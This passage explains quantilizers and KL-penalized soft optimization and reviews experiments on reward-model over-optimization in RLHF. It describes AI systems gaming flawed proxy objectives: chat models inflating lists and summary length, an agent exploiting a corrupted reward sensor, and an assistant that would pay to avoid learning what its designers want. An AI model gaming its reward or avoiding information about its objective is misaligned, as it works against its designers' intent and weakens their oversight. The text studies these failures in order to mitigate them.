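2. Let M be the largest value of the ratio π(a)/γ(a) for any action. The sum in line 1 is at most M × Σ γ(a) × c(a), and so at most M × k.
3. Some hidden cost reaches this limit. Suppose the action with the largest ratio has a hidden cost of k/γ(a) and every other action has none. The average under the base distribution is then exactly k, and the policy's expected cost is π(a) × k/γ(a) = M × k.
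4. The lowest true value that the policy can have is therefore Σ π(a) × U(a) − M × k.
5. Hold M fixed and write it as 1/q. No action can then have a probability above γ(a)/q. To get the highest average proxy score within that limit, give the best-scoring action its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the q-quantilizer.
6. So for any policy there is a quantilizer whose worst-case cost is no higher and whose average proxy score is no lower.

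If a policy takes an action that the base distribution never takes, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. MIRI's announcement gives the bound in terms of q. Whatever the hidden costs are, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with a set of priors containing every probability distribution over the objectives that meet the bound on average hidden cost. A policy's expected value under such a prior is an average of its values under single objectives, so it is never lower than the policy's value under the worst of them.

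### One hundred actions

Suppose there are 100 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy scores from 1 to 100, and let k be 2. The hidden costs then total at most 200. An agent that samples evenly from the top n actions has an average proxy score of 100.5 − n/2. In the worst case, one of those actions carries the whole cost of 200, and the agent takes it one time in n. So the agent is guaranteed an average true value of 100.5 − n/2 − 200/n.

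| Actions sampled | Average proxy score | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 (full maximization) | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Top 5 | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Top 10 | 95.5 | 20 | 75.5 |
| Top 20 | 90.5 | 10 | 80.5 |
| Top 50 | 75.5 | 4 | 71.5 |
| All 100 (base distribution) | 50.5 | 2 | 48.5 |

The best choice is the top 20 actions. The guarantee is the total score of the sampled actions, less 200, divided by their number, so adding an action raises it only if that action scores more than the current guarantee. With 19 actions the guarantee is about 80.47, so adding the action that scores 81 raises it. With 20 it is 80.5, so adding the action that scores 80 would lower it.

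To an operator who can see only the proxy scores (the second column), sampling fewer actions always looks better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about AI agents that are part of the world they act on, criticizes quantilization because adjusting the setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The right setting depends on k, which the operator may have guessed. If k is really 8, the top 20 guarantee only 50.5, and the best choice is the top 40, which guarantee 60.5. If k is above 50.5, even the base distribution has a negative guarantee, and an agent with the option of doing nothing, at a value of 0, should take it.

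### Why the agent has to choose at random

The quantilizer's protection comes from randomizing, and aiming lower does not help by itself. If an agent always takes the action with a score of 90, all the hidden cost may fall on that action, so its guarantee is 90 − 200 = −110. MIRI calls quantilization a way to formalize *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. But a satisficer that always takes the same good-enough action gets no benefit from the theorem. *Embedded Agency* compares the quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even if the person cannot vouch for any particular apple.

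The random choice is a hedge, since an even mixture of the top 20 actions has a guarantee of 80.5, while each action alone has one between −119 and −100.

Like Raiffa's coin, this hedge works only if the unknown state is fixed before the draw. If the whole cost could be placed on the chosen action after the draw, the quantilizer's guarantee would be 90.5 − 200 = −109.5, which is worse than full maximization. The condition usually holds, because what the designers want does not normally depend on the agent's random draw. It fails if someone hostile can watch the agent and respond to what it does, as when a fraudster sees which reply the shop's assistant has sent and then looks for a way to exploit it.

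### Hidden gains

Taylor assumed that an action's true value is never higher than its proxy score. Carey (2019) dropped that assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, where *specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. In Carey's version, people demonstrate a task, and their demonstrations form the base distribution. An action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The only requirement is that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The idea is that good teachers may leave things out of their instructions but will still take them into account when they do the task.

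The best policy then depends on the limits on the hidden reward of a single action. The table applies Carey's theorems to the 100 actions, again with k = 2.

| Hidden reward of any one action | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | Sample the top 20 | 80.5 |
| At most 6 | Sample the top 40 | 66.5 |
| At least −40, no upper limit | Full maximization | 60 |
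| At least −60, no upper limit | Base distribution | 48.5 |
| No limits | Base distribution | 48.5 |

Suppose first that an action can be better than its score by up to 6. If the agent samples from the top 40, the other 60 actions may each have a hidden gain of 6, or 360 in total. The top 40 can then have hidden losses totalling 560 while the average hidden gain or loss over all 100 actions stays at −2. Those losses come to 14 per action and lower the top 40's average from 80.5 to 66.5. Hidden gains among the actions the agent avoids can offset hidden losses among those it takes, so the best quantilizer stays closer to the base distribution.

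If hidden gains have no limit but no action can hide a loss of more than 40, all of the top 20 actions may have that loss, with large gains elsewhere to balance the average. Sampling from the top 20 then guarantees 50.5, whereas full maximization guarantees 100 − 40 = 60. If the limit on losses is 60, full maximization guarantees only 40 and the base distribution does better. Carey proves that in this setting no policy has a higher guarantee than the better of full maximization and the base distribution. A quantilizer with q below 1 leaves some actions out, and in the worst case those actions hold all the gains. A policy can be partly protected only by mixing in the whole base distribution, and the guarantee of such a mixture is a weighted average of the two extremes' guarantees.

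If possible losses and gains have no limit, any departure from the base distribution can be disastrous. If the agent takes one action more often than people do and another less often, the first may cause an enormous loss and the second an enormous gain. These cancel in the average over the base distribution but not in the agent's own average, so only exact imitation is guaranteed to avoid disaster.

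The trouble comes from the hidden gains, not from the limit on losses. If there are no hidden gains and every hidden loss is at most 40, sampling the top 20 still guarantees 80.5, against 60 for full maximization. The guarantee therefore depends on what the designers know about the base distribution. If they know that the average *size* of the gap between proxy and true value is at most 2, sampling the top 20 again guarantees 80.5, because hidden gains count towards that limit as well as losses. But from a good track record they can learn only that gains and losses have roughly balanced. The shop may know that its staff's replies do the business good overall, without knowing whether this comes from many small successes or from a few triumphs that make up for a few disasters. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor herself showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have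 either very high or very low value. An agent that samples only the top of such a distribution could miss the triumphs while still choosing the disasters.

So quantilization suits tasks in which the proxy never underestimates true value. One of Carey's examples is a pinball game whose designer wants a high score, but not one earned by trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces there indefinitely. The true value of a game is its score minus a penalty for time spent on this trick, so the hidden reward is never positive. For an assistant with wide powers to act in the world, it is much harder to be sure that no action could turn out far better than its score.

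### The KL penalty as a game

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, designers more often limit departure from a base distribution with a KL penalty. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(a) × r(a) − τ × KL(π‖γ),

where r(a) is the reward that the designers have specified, which plays the part of the proxy, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is known as *exponential tilting*. The agent multiplies each base probability by exp(r(a)/τ) and then rescales, so that

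π*(a) = γ(a) × exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(a) × exp(r(a)/τ).

Rearranging the formula gives r(a) = τ × log Z + τ × log(π*(a)/γ(a)). Substituting this for r(a) shows that any policy π has a penalized score of τ × log Z − τ × KL(π‖π*). The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π is π*, so π* is the best policy, and its score is τ × log Z.

If two actions have base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 5, and τ is 1, then Z = 0.9 + 0.1 × 148.4 = 15.74. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.9/15.74 = 0.057 and the second with probability 0.943, and its penalized score is log 15.74 = 2.756.

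Nothing in this calculation mentions an unknown objective. But Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that the agent chooses exactly as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then subtracts a cost from the reward of each action. The adversary pays a charge that grows exponentially with those costs. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the charge into a limit on what the adversary can do. If Δ(a) is the amount subtracted from the reward of action a, with negative amounts for increases, the adversary can choose any changes for which

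Σ γ(a) × exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The expected reward after the worst allowed change is equal to the penalized score:

1. Write ν(a) for γ(a) × exp(Δ(a)/τ). The limit is that the ν(a) add up to at most 1.
2. Then Δ(a) = τ × log(ν(a)/γ(a)), so the agent's expected loss, Σ π(a) × Δ(a), is τ × KL(π‖γ) − τ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/ν(a)).
3. The last sum is never negative when the ν(a) add up to at most 1. So the expected loss is at most τ × KL(π‖γ).
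4. The loss reaches this amount when ν = π, which means that Δ(a) = τ × log(π(a)/γ(a)).

So the adversary does the most harm by lowering the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the base distribution does, and raising the rewards of those it takes less often. In the example, it raises the first reward from 0 to 2.756 and lowers the second from 5 to 2.756, which makes them equal. Ortega and Lee prove that the rewards are always equal under the best policy, and note that this is a familiar feature of equilibrium in games. If one action still had a higher reward after the adversary's changes, the agent would do better to take it more often.

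The adversary cannot lower every reward at once. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. Sometimes wandering off protects the agent against the possibility that the pill is worth less than the designers specified.

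In the two-action example, the insurance adds little to the guarantee. Against the same adversary, always taking the second action guarantees 5 − log 10 = 2.697, compared with 2.756 for the tilted policy. Raising τ to 5 gives the adversary more freedom. The best policy then takes the second action only 23% of the time and guarantees 0.79, while always taking it guarantees −6.5.

### How rare actions differ under the two methods

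Quantilizers and KL-penalized agents both guard against worst-case objectives, but from very different sets. The quantilizer's set limits the average hidden loss under the base distribution, while the KL-penalized agent's set limits the average of the exponential of that loss, so large losses use up the limit much faster.

Consider an action that people take once in a million times. With k = 2, the quantilizer allows for a hidden cost of up to 2 million on that action. With τ = 1, the KL-penalized agent allows for a hidden cost of at most log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Suppose a fault in the reward gives the action a score of 20 and every other action scores 0. The KL-penalized agent multiplies the action's base probability by exp(20), or about 485 million, before normalizing, and so takes it 99.8% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times.

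A KL penalty can therefore seem strict when scores differ by a few points but still fail when the proxy is badly wrong about something rare, which is the case soft optimization is meant to cover. Raising τ or capping the reward would help, but designers would need some idea of how large the errors could be.

### Whose choice the penalty falls on

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule, which economists use to model ambiguity aversion, applies a KL penalty to nature's choice of prior. Soft optimization applies the penalty to the agent's own choice of actions, so the shared KL term does not by itself mean that a KL-penalized agent has ambiguity-averse preferences.

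Ortega and Lee's paper contains a formula that covers both. For a number β, a starting distribution p and utilities U(x), it gives the value

(1/β) × log( Σ p(x) × exp(β × U(x)) ).

This is close to the highest utility when β is large and positive, the average when β is near zero, and the lowest utility when β is large and negative. A KL-penalized agent has β = 1/τ, and a person with multiplier preferences has β = −1/θ. The table compares the two for a starting distribution of (0.9, 0.1) over utilities of 0 and 5, with τ = θ = 1.

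| Who can move the probabilities | Resulting probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, at a charge | (0.057, 0.943) | 2.756 |
| Nobody | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Nature, at a charge | (0.9993, 0.0007) | 0.105 |

In the multiplier rule, the distribution is a belief about which state is true, while for the KL-penalized agent the same distribution is a default way of behaving that may not reflect anyone's beliefs. A person with multiplier preferences who comes to trust the odds will follow the expected-utility rule, but a KL-penalized agent whose designers become certain that the reward is right will keep taking the worse action 5.7% of the time until someone lowers τ.

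The KL penalty is therefore linked to worst-case choice through the adversary who changes the rewards, not through the multiplier rule, and the link concerns the agent's choices, not its reasons. Ortega and Lee were originally studying agents with limited resources for planning. On that reading, the KL term measures the resources needed to work out something better than the default, and no one needs to doubt the objective. Brekelmans and colleagues list other reasons why engineers use such penalties, such as making training work better. Ortega and Lee also note that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. Soares's Paranoid Perry example raised the same difficulty about describing maxmin agents as Bayesians.

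An agent's policy alone does not determine which objectives it guards against, because two agents can behave identically in every situation and still correspond to different sets of possible objectives. For example, many reinforcement learning systems replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With an even base distribution, the two differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy, but their adversaries differ. Under the entropy bonus, the worst-case adversary subtracts τ × log π(a) from the reward of each action. This quantity is never positive, so the adversary only ever raises rewards, and with two or more actions it cannot leave the original reward unchanged. Brekelmans and colleagues note that earlier work on the entropy version had seemed to imply, oddly, that the policy was not robust to the very reward used in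 training, and they recommend the KL version for analysis.

### Where the feared objectives come from

In the three-colour urn problem, the bettor's set of priors comes from what they know about the balls. The set of objectives a quantilizer guards against comes from the base distribution and the number k. It includes objectives under which an action people rarely take is terrible, whether or not anyone has studied that action.

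Suppose the shop has thoroughly tested one unusual reply, the action with a proxy score of 100, and knows that it has no hidden cost. An ambiguity-averse manager would tell the assistant to send that reply every time, which guarantees 100. The quantilizer still picks it only one time in 20. Even if the tests show only that its hidden cost is at most 10, always sending it guarantees 90, which is more than 80.5. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which covers the case where the bound on the average is all that anyone knows. Evidence about particular actions rules out some of the feared objectives, so the quantilizer may no longer be the best policy.

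A quantilizer therefore favours common actions over rare ones, rather than known odds over unknown ones. The two preferences agree when people understand common actions better than rare ones, which is often true and is presumably why designers trust the base distribution. They disagree about a rare action that somebody has tested and about a common one whose effects nobody has checked.

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions should come from, and how designers could estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Auditing the base distribution is one way to estimate the error, but a sample of ordinary behaviour is least likely to contain the hidden costs that matter most to a quantilizer. The shop could check a thousand past replies, work out what each one really cost, and take the average as its estimate of k. A true average of 2 could come entirely from a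 reply that staff send once in a million times, at a cost of 2 million. The audit would miss that reply 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero.

A usable base distribution is also hard to obtain. The agent must be able to sample from it, and it must include enough good but unusual actions for the top few per cent to be useful. A record of what people have done may not contain such actions. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

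Designers could instead list the objectives that remain plausible after looking at the evidence, and have the agent judge each action by its worst case over those objectives. That would be closer to what the bettor at the urn does. But someone would have to decide which objectives belong in the set, and as with the health official and the vaccine, a maxmin agent's choice can depend entirely on that decision.

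## Experiments with caution about imperfect reward models

Developers of chat assistants have the same problem as the shop, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from this to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the assistant to score highly on the reward model, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The reward model is the proxy objective, and the assistant's distribution over answers before this training is the base distribution.

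To test whether caution helps, an experimenter has to know the true objective, and asking people to judge every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

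The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *over-optimization*. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, let the gold score start at 0, and let α and β be constants that depend on the proxy. The results fitted two formulas:

- For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score is d × (α − β × d).
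- For reinforcement learning, it is d × (α − β × log d).

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β it is lower than before any optimization. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Best-of-n is a form of soft optimization because it returns any given answer at most n times as often as the starting model would, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The curve therefore shows how the gold score changes as the cap loosens.

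*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train the assistant directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted there too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the experiment by Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical precedent, but notes that the experiment gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

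### Combining several reward models

A developer who trains several reward models has several candidate objectives and can apply a cautious rule to them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each answer in one of three ways:

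- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

In some runs, a quarter of the comparisons were mislabelled on purpose, because human annotators disagree at least that often. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three methods (taking the mean score, taking the lowest score, and penalizing variance) beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization. The mean over-optimized when the labels were noisy, since one proxy that badly overrates an answer can pull the mean up.

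The lowest-score method resembles the maxmin rule but is more cautious. Suppose one reward model gives reply A a score of 10 and reply B a score of 0, and another does the reverse. An assistant that tosses a coin between A and B has an average score of 5 under either model, so its maxmin rating is 5. Its rating under the lowest-score method is 0, because the lowest score of each reply is 0. Hedging by choosing at random therefore doesn't raise the assistant's rating under this method. Taking the minimum reply by reply amounts to applying the maxmin rule to a larger set of objectives, which includes one that scores each reply with whichever model rates it lowest. Making a set of priors rectangular can enlarge it in much the same way.

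The variance penalty has the same form as the small-stakes approximation to the smooth model, which subtracts ½Aσ² from the average, so λ corresponds to ½A. Here too, the penalty applies to each reply separately, even when disagreements over different replies would cancel out across the whole policy.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on real human preferences. The models differed in the random seed used either for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, or for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general language skills. Because the preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, they determine the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. Each model could add any constant to its scores for a prompt, so the lowest score from five models would be meaningless without a common zero. To set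 one, they added a small penalty during training that pulls scores towards zero.

The table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. The five models in each ensemble had different pretraining seeds. The system chose the best of 64 candidates for summaries and the best of 32 for dialogue.

| How the system scored answers | Summaries, 220-million-parameter reward models | Summaries, 3-billion-parameter reward models | Dialogue, 3-billion-parameter reward models |
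|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Lowest of five | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Most of the gain came from having five models, not from being cautious about them. Caution helped a little when the reward models were small and made results one or two percentage points worse when they were large. This fits the earlier experiment better than it seems, because choosing the best of 12,500 answers tests a reward model much more harshly than choosing the best of 64, and a quarter of the labels were wrong in the runs where the mean failed.

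Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, the mean of five reached 87.3% on summaries instead of 90.0%. Even with different pretraining seeds, they found five kinds of bad behaviour that the ensemble failed to prevent. In dialogue, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human data but roughly half after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

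Coste and colleagues say that using the lowest score prevents over-optimization as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. That assumption failed, which in terms of the maxmin rule means that the true objective was outside the set, and no degree of caution within a set protects against an objective the set leaves out.

Training five reward models takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers, and found less over-optimization than with an ordinary reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this and other designs, some of which average the parameters of separately trained models. Sharing most of a network saves computation, but the results on pretraining seeds suggest that the network's outputs will also share more errors.

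### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave little protection beyond that of stopping the training early. Whatever the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Coste and colleagues found the penalty more useful when combined with cautious ensembles. Reinforcement learning with the ensembles alone still led to some over-optimization, but adding a penalty weight of 0.01 stopped this with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

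How much a penalty costs depends on how good the reward model is. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer against single reward models of two sizes at several penalty weights, and had the larger reward model judge the results:

| KL penalty weight | Score with a 220-million-parameter reward model | Score with a 3-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.73 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.59 |
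| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.74 |

A moderate penalty prevented most of the damage with the poor reward model, but every increase in the penalty made the summaries worse with the better one. A developer who does not know how good the reward model is cannot use the proxy score to choose the right penalty weight.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and ask how often the base distribution produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

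Suppose that some ordinary replies have a wrongly high score t, and that the starting assistant sends one with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. An assistant can raise its average score by 10 by sending a reply scoring 1,000 one time in 100, with a KL divergence from the starting assistant of only about 0.15. It can get the same gain by sending a reply scoring 1,000,000 one time in 100,000, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases nearly all its replies are the same as before, so their true value has hardly changed. If the probability were exp(−t), a light tail, the same gain would take a divergence of about 10 either way.

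Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. They prove a similar pair of results for an agent that samples at random from the replies above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution, so optimizing leaves the agent no better or worse off.

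They then examined two open reward models. In most of the samples they drew, the scores were roughly normally distributed, and a search for replies with extreme scores found nothing dangerous. An assistant that sent the best reply from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise its average score by less than 0.03. So the tails look light, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible replies.

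Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization, which light-tailed and independent errors should prevent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of the replies' true quality. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling replies have noisy scores, while very good and very bad replies are scored exactly. Selecting ever higher scores then yields middling replies with inflated proxy scores, and the average true value ends up the same as before selection.

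### Penalties on where the agent ends up

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. In a task with many steps, small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by the KL measure, while the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

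They propose comparing *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, the average of μ/ν − 1 under the agent's policy, where μ and ν are the frequencies of a state and action under the agent's policy and the base policy. If the agent does something a million times as often as the base policy, each occurrence adds about 13.8 to the KL average and about a million to the χ² average, so the χ² penalty is much stricter about actions the base policy rarely takes.

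Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75, but a proxy gain of 1 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.25. The bound holds for every true reward with that correlation, so it is a worst-case guarantee like the quantilizer's.

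The table shows the true reward in five simulated tasks, as the median of five runs with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
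| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every task. The KL penalty prevented disaster but brought no real improvement on the pandemic and insulin tasks. The χ² penalty beat the base policy in every task. It gained 25 of the 29 points that training on the true reward would have gained on the insulin task, but only about 1 of nearly 10 on the pandemic task. Staying close to a mediocre base policy sacrifices a lot of performance when much better policies are very different from it.

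### Stopping early and choosing at random

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy reward too hard lowers the true reward. They used thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards on some squares, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with another reward drawn at random. As they optimized harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimizing less never gave a higher true reward than the hardest setting, and could have given a lower one. The proportion depends on how they built the proxies, so it is little evidence of how often a learned reward model would cause a drop. They also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop, and a training method that maximizes the worst-case reward when the true one is uncertain.

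Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that see a false reward in some states, like a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. They prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst agent, because for every true reward there is an opposite one that, with a suitable corruption, produces the same observations. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

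Caution therefore needs an assumption about the errors. Suppose that at most 5 of 100 states are corrupt and at least 50 have a true reward of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. A maximizer may settle in a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.5 picks a corrupt one at most 5 times in 55, so its average true reward is at least 0.45. In simple simulations, a quantilizing agent obtained much more true reward than an ordinary learner, but its results varied more between runs. The advantage disappears if good states are as rare as corrupt ones.

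### Whether good results make caution rational

Good results in tests do not by themselves show that a rule is rational, and a Bayesian can explain the successes of caution without accepting ambiguity aversion. Gao and colleagues give the relevant formula. If true value X and error Z are independent and normal with mean zero, the best estimate of the true value of a reply with proxy score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

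When the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. Disagreement among reward models is a sign that Z is large, so a Bayesian would also mark down a high-scoring reply on which they disagree. The cautious rules and the Bayesian differ on replies with below-average scores, which the formula marks up and the cautious rules mark down further. Optimization rarely selects such replies, so the experiments do not test this difference. The formula is incomplete, because it implies that the gold score never falls while the proxy score rises.

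The experimenters also judged every rule by its average gold score over many prompts or runs, which is the standard a Bayesian would use. They often chose the strength of a penalty by looking at the true reward, but a developer who could do that would not need to be cautious about the proxy.

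## Whether soft optimizers are inconsistent or exploitable

The experiments on reward models tested cautious rules on one reply at a time. An assistant that works for months will learn more about what its designers want, so objections about how ambiguity-averse agents choose over time may apply to it too. Those objections were developed for people making bets. The calculations about the shop's assistant are illustrations, not published results, unless a source is named.

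### An agent that would rather not know

Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 90 branches, and the assistant will work for one of them, chosen at random. Thirty branches want quick replies. The other 60 each want either thorough or friendly replies, in an unknown proportion. A reply style is worth 100 to a branch that wants it and 0 to any other. The assistant is now like the bettor at the three-colour urn, with quick, thorough and friendly in place of red, black and yellow.

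Like that bettor, a maxmin assistant that updates prior by prior plans on the thorough and friendly style, but switches to the quick and friendly one if it learns that its branch does not want friendliness. If it is sophisticated, it would give up as much as 33.3 to avoid learning whether its branch wants friendly replies. Avoiding this information is worse in an assistant than in a bettor, because designers want an assistant to ask about its objective when it is unsure of it.

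A quantilizer in Taylor's setting does not have this trait if the news is only about the objective. Its designers assume that the hidden cost of the base distribution averages at most k under every objective that might be true. News can only rule out some of these objectives, which cannot make a policy's worst case worse. With the 100 actions and k = 2, sampling from the top 20 guarantees 80.5 before the news and at least 80.5 after it. The urn bettor is worse off because they also know that the chance of red is 1/3.

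The protection disappears if the designers know k only as an average over the possible objectives. The staff's replies might have a hidden cost of 2 for certain, a 1% chance of a cost averaging 200, or a 0.01% chance of one averaging 20,000. Sampling from the top 20 still guarantees an expected value of 80.5. Now suppose the assistant will find out whether there is any hidden cost. If there is, the cost could be of any size, so even copying the staff has no guaranteed value, and the assistant does nothing, at a value of 0. Since a hidden cost may be certain, an assistant that expects to find out is guaranteed only 0. It would give up as much as 80.5 to avoid finding out.

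The trait also returns when the agent learns something that links the objective to a chance event with known odds. The quantilizer's own random draw is one such event. Once the agent has drawn the action that scores 90, that action guarantees only −110, while another draw would again guarantee 80.5. A maxmin agent that reconsidered at this point would pay up to 190.5 for another draw and then want yet another, like the naive bettor who keeps paying to toss Raiffa's coin again. A quantilizer avoids this only if it takes whatever action it draws.

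### One draw for each step or one for the whole plan

Most tasks take several actions, so designers must also decide whether the quantilizer draws single actions or whole plans. With q = 0.1, any action is at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the quantilizer makes a new draw at each of five steps, these limits multiply, so a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. If it ranks whole five-step plans by their proxy scores and draws once from the top tenth, the limit for any sequence is 10.

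Suppose a customer will drop a complaint after five discouraging messages in a row, and each message from staff has a 1 in 20 chance of being discouraging, whatever they sent before. Staff then send five in a row in one conversation out of 3.2 million. A quantilizer that draws whole plans does so in at most one conversation out of 320,000. One that draws each message separately may send a discouraging message half the time, and so may send five in a row in one conversation out of 32.

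If the steps are independent and each hidden cost depends on a single action, a case that Taylor studied, separate draws keep the expected total cost to at most 10 times the staff's, because that limit holds at each step. Separate draws also score much higher. Suppose a plan has five steps, each offering 100 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 100. Drawing from the top 10 actions at each step gives an average of 95.5 per step. Drawing from the top tenth of whole plans gives about 73, because a plan can reach the top tenth with several mediocre steps. Which design is better therefore depends on whether harm can build up across steps.

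Drawing at each step is like naive choice, because the agent decides afresh at each point. Drawing a whole plan and carrying it out is like resolute choice. An agent that draws a whole plan but redraws after every step, from the top tenth of the ways to continue, loses its guarantee, because it may take each action 10 times as often as the base distribution does and the limits multiply to 100,000 again. To keep the limit of 10, it must stick to the plan it first drew, even when redrawing would give a higher expected score.

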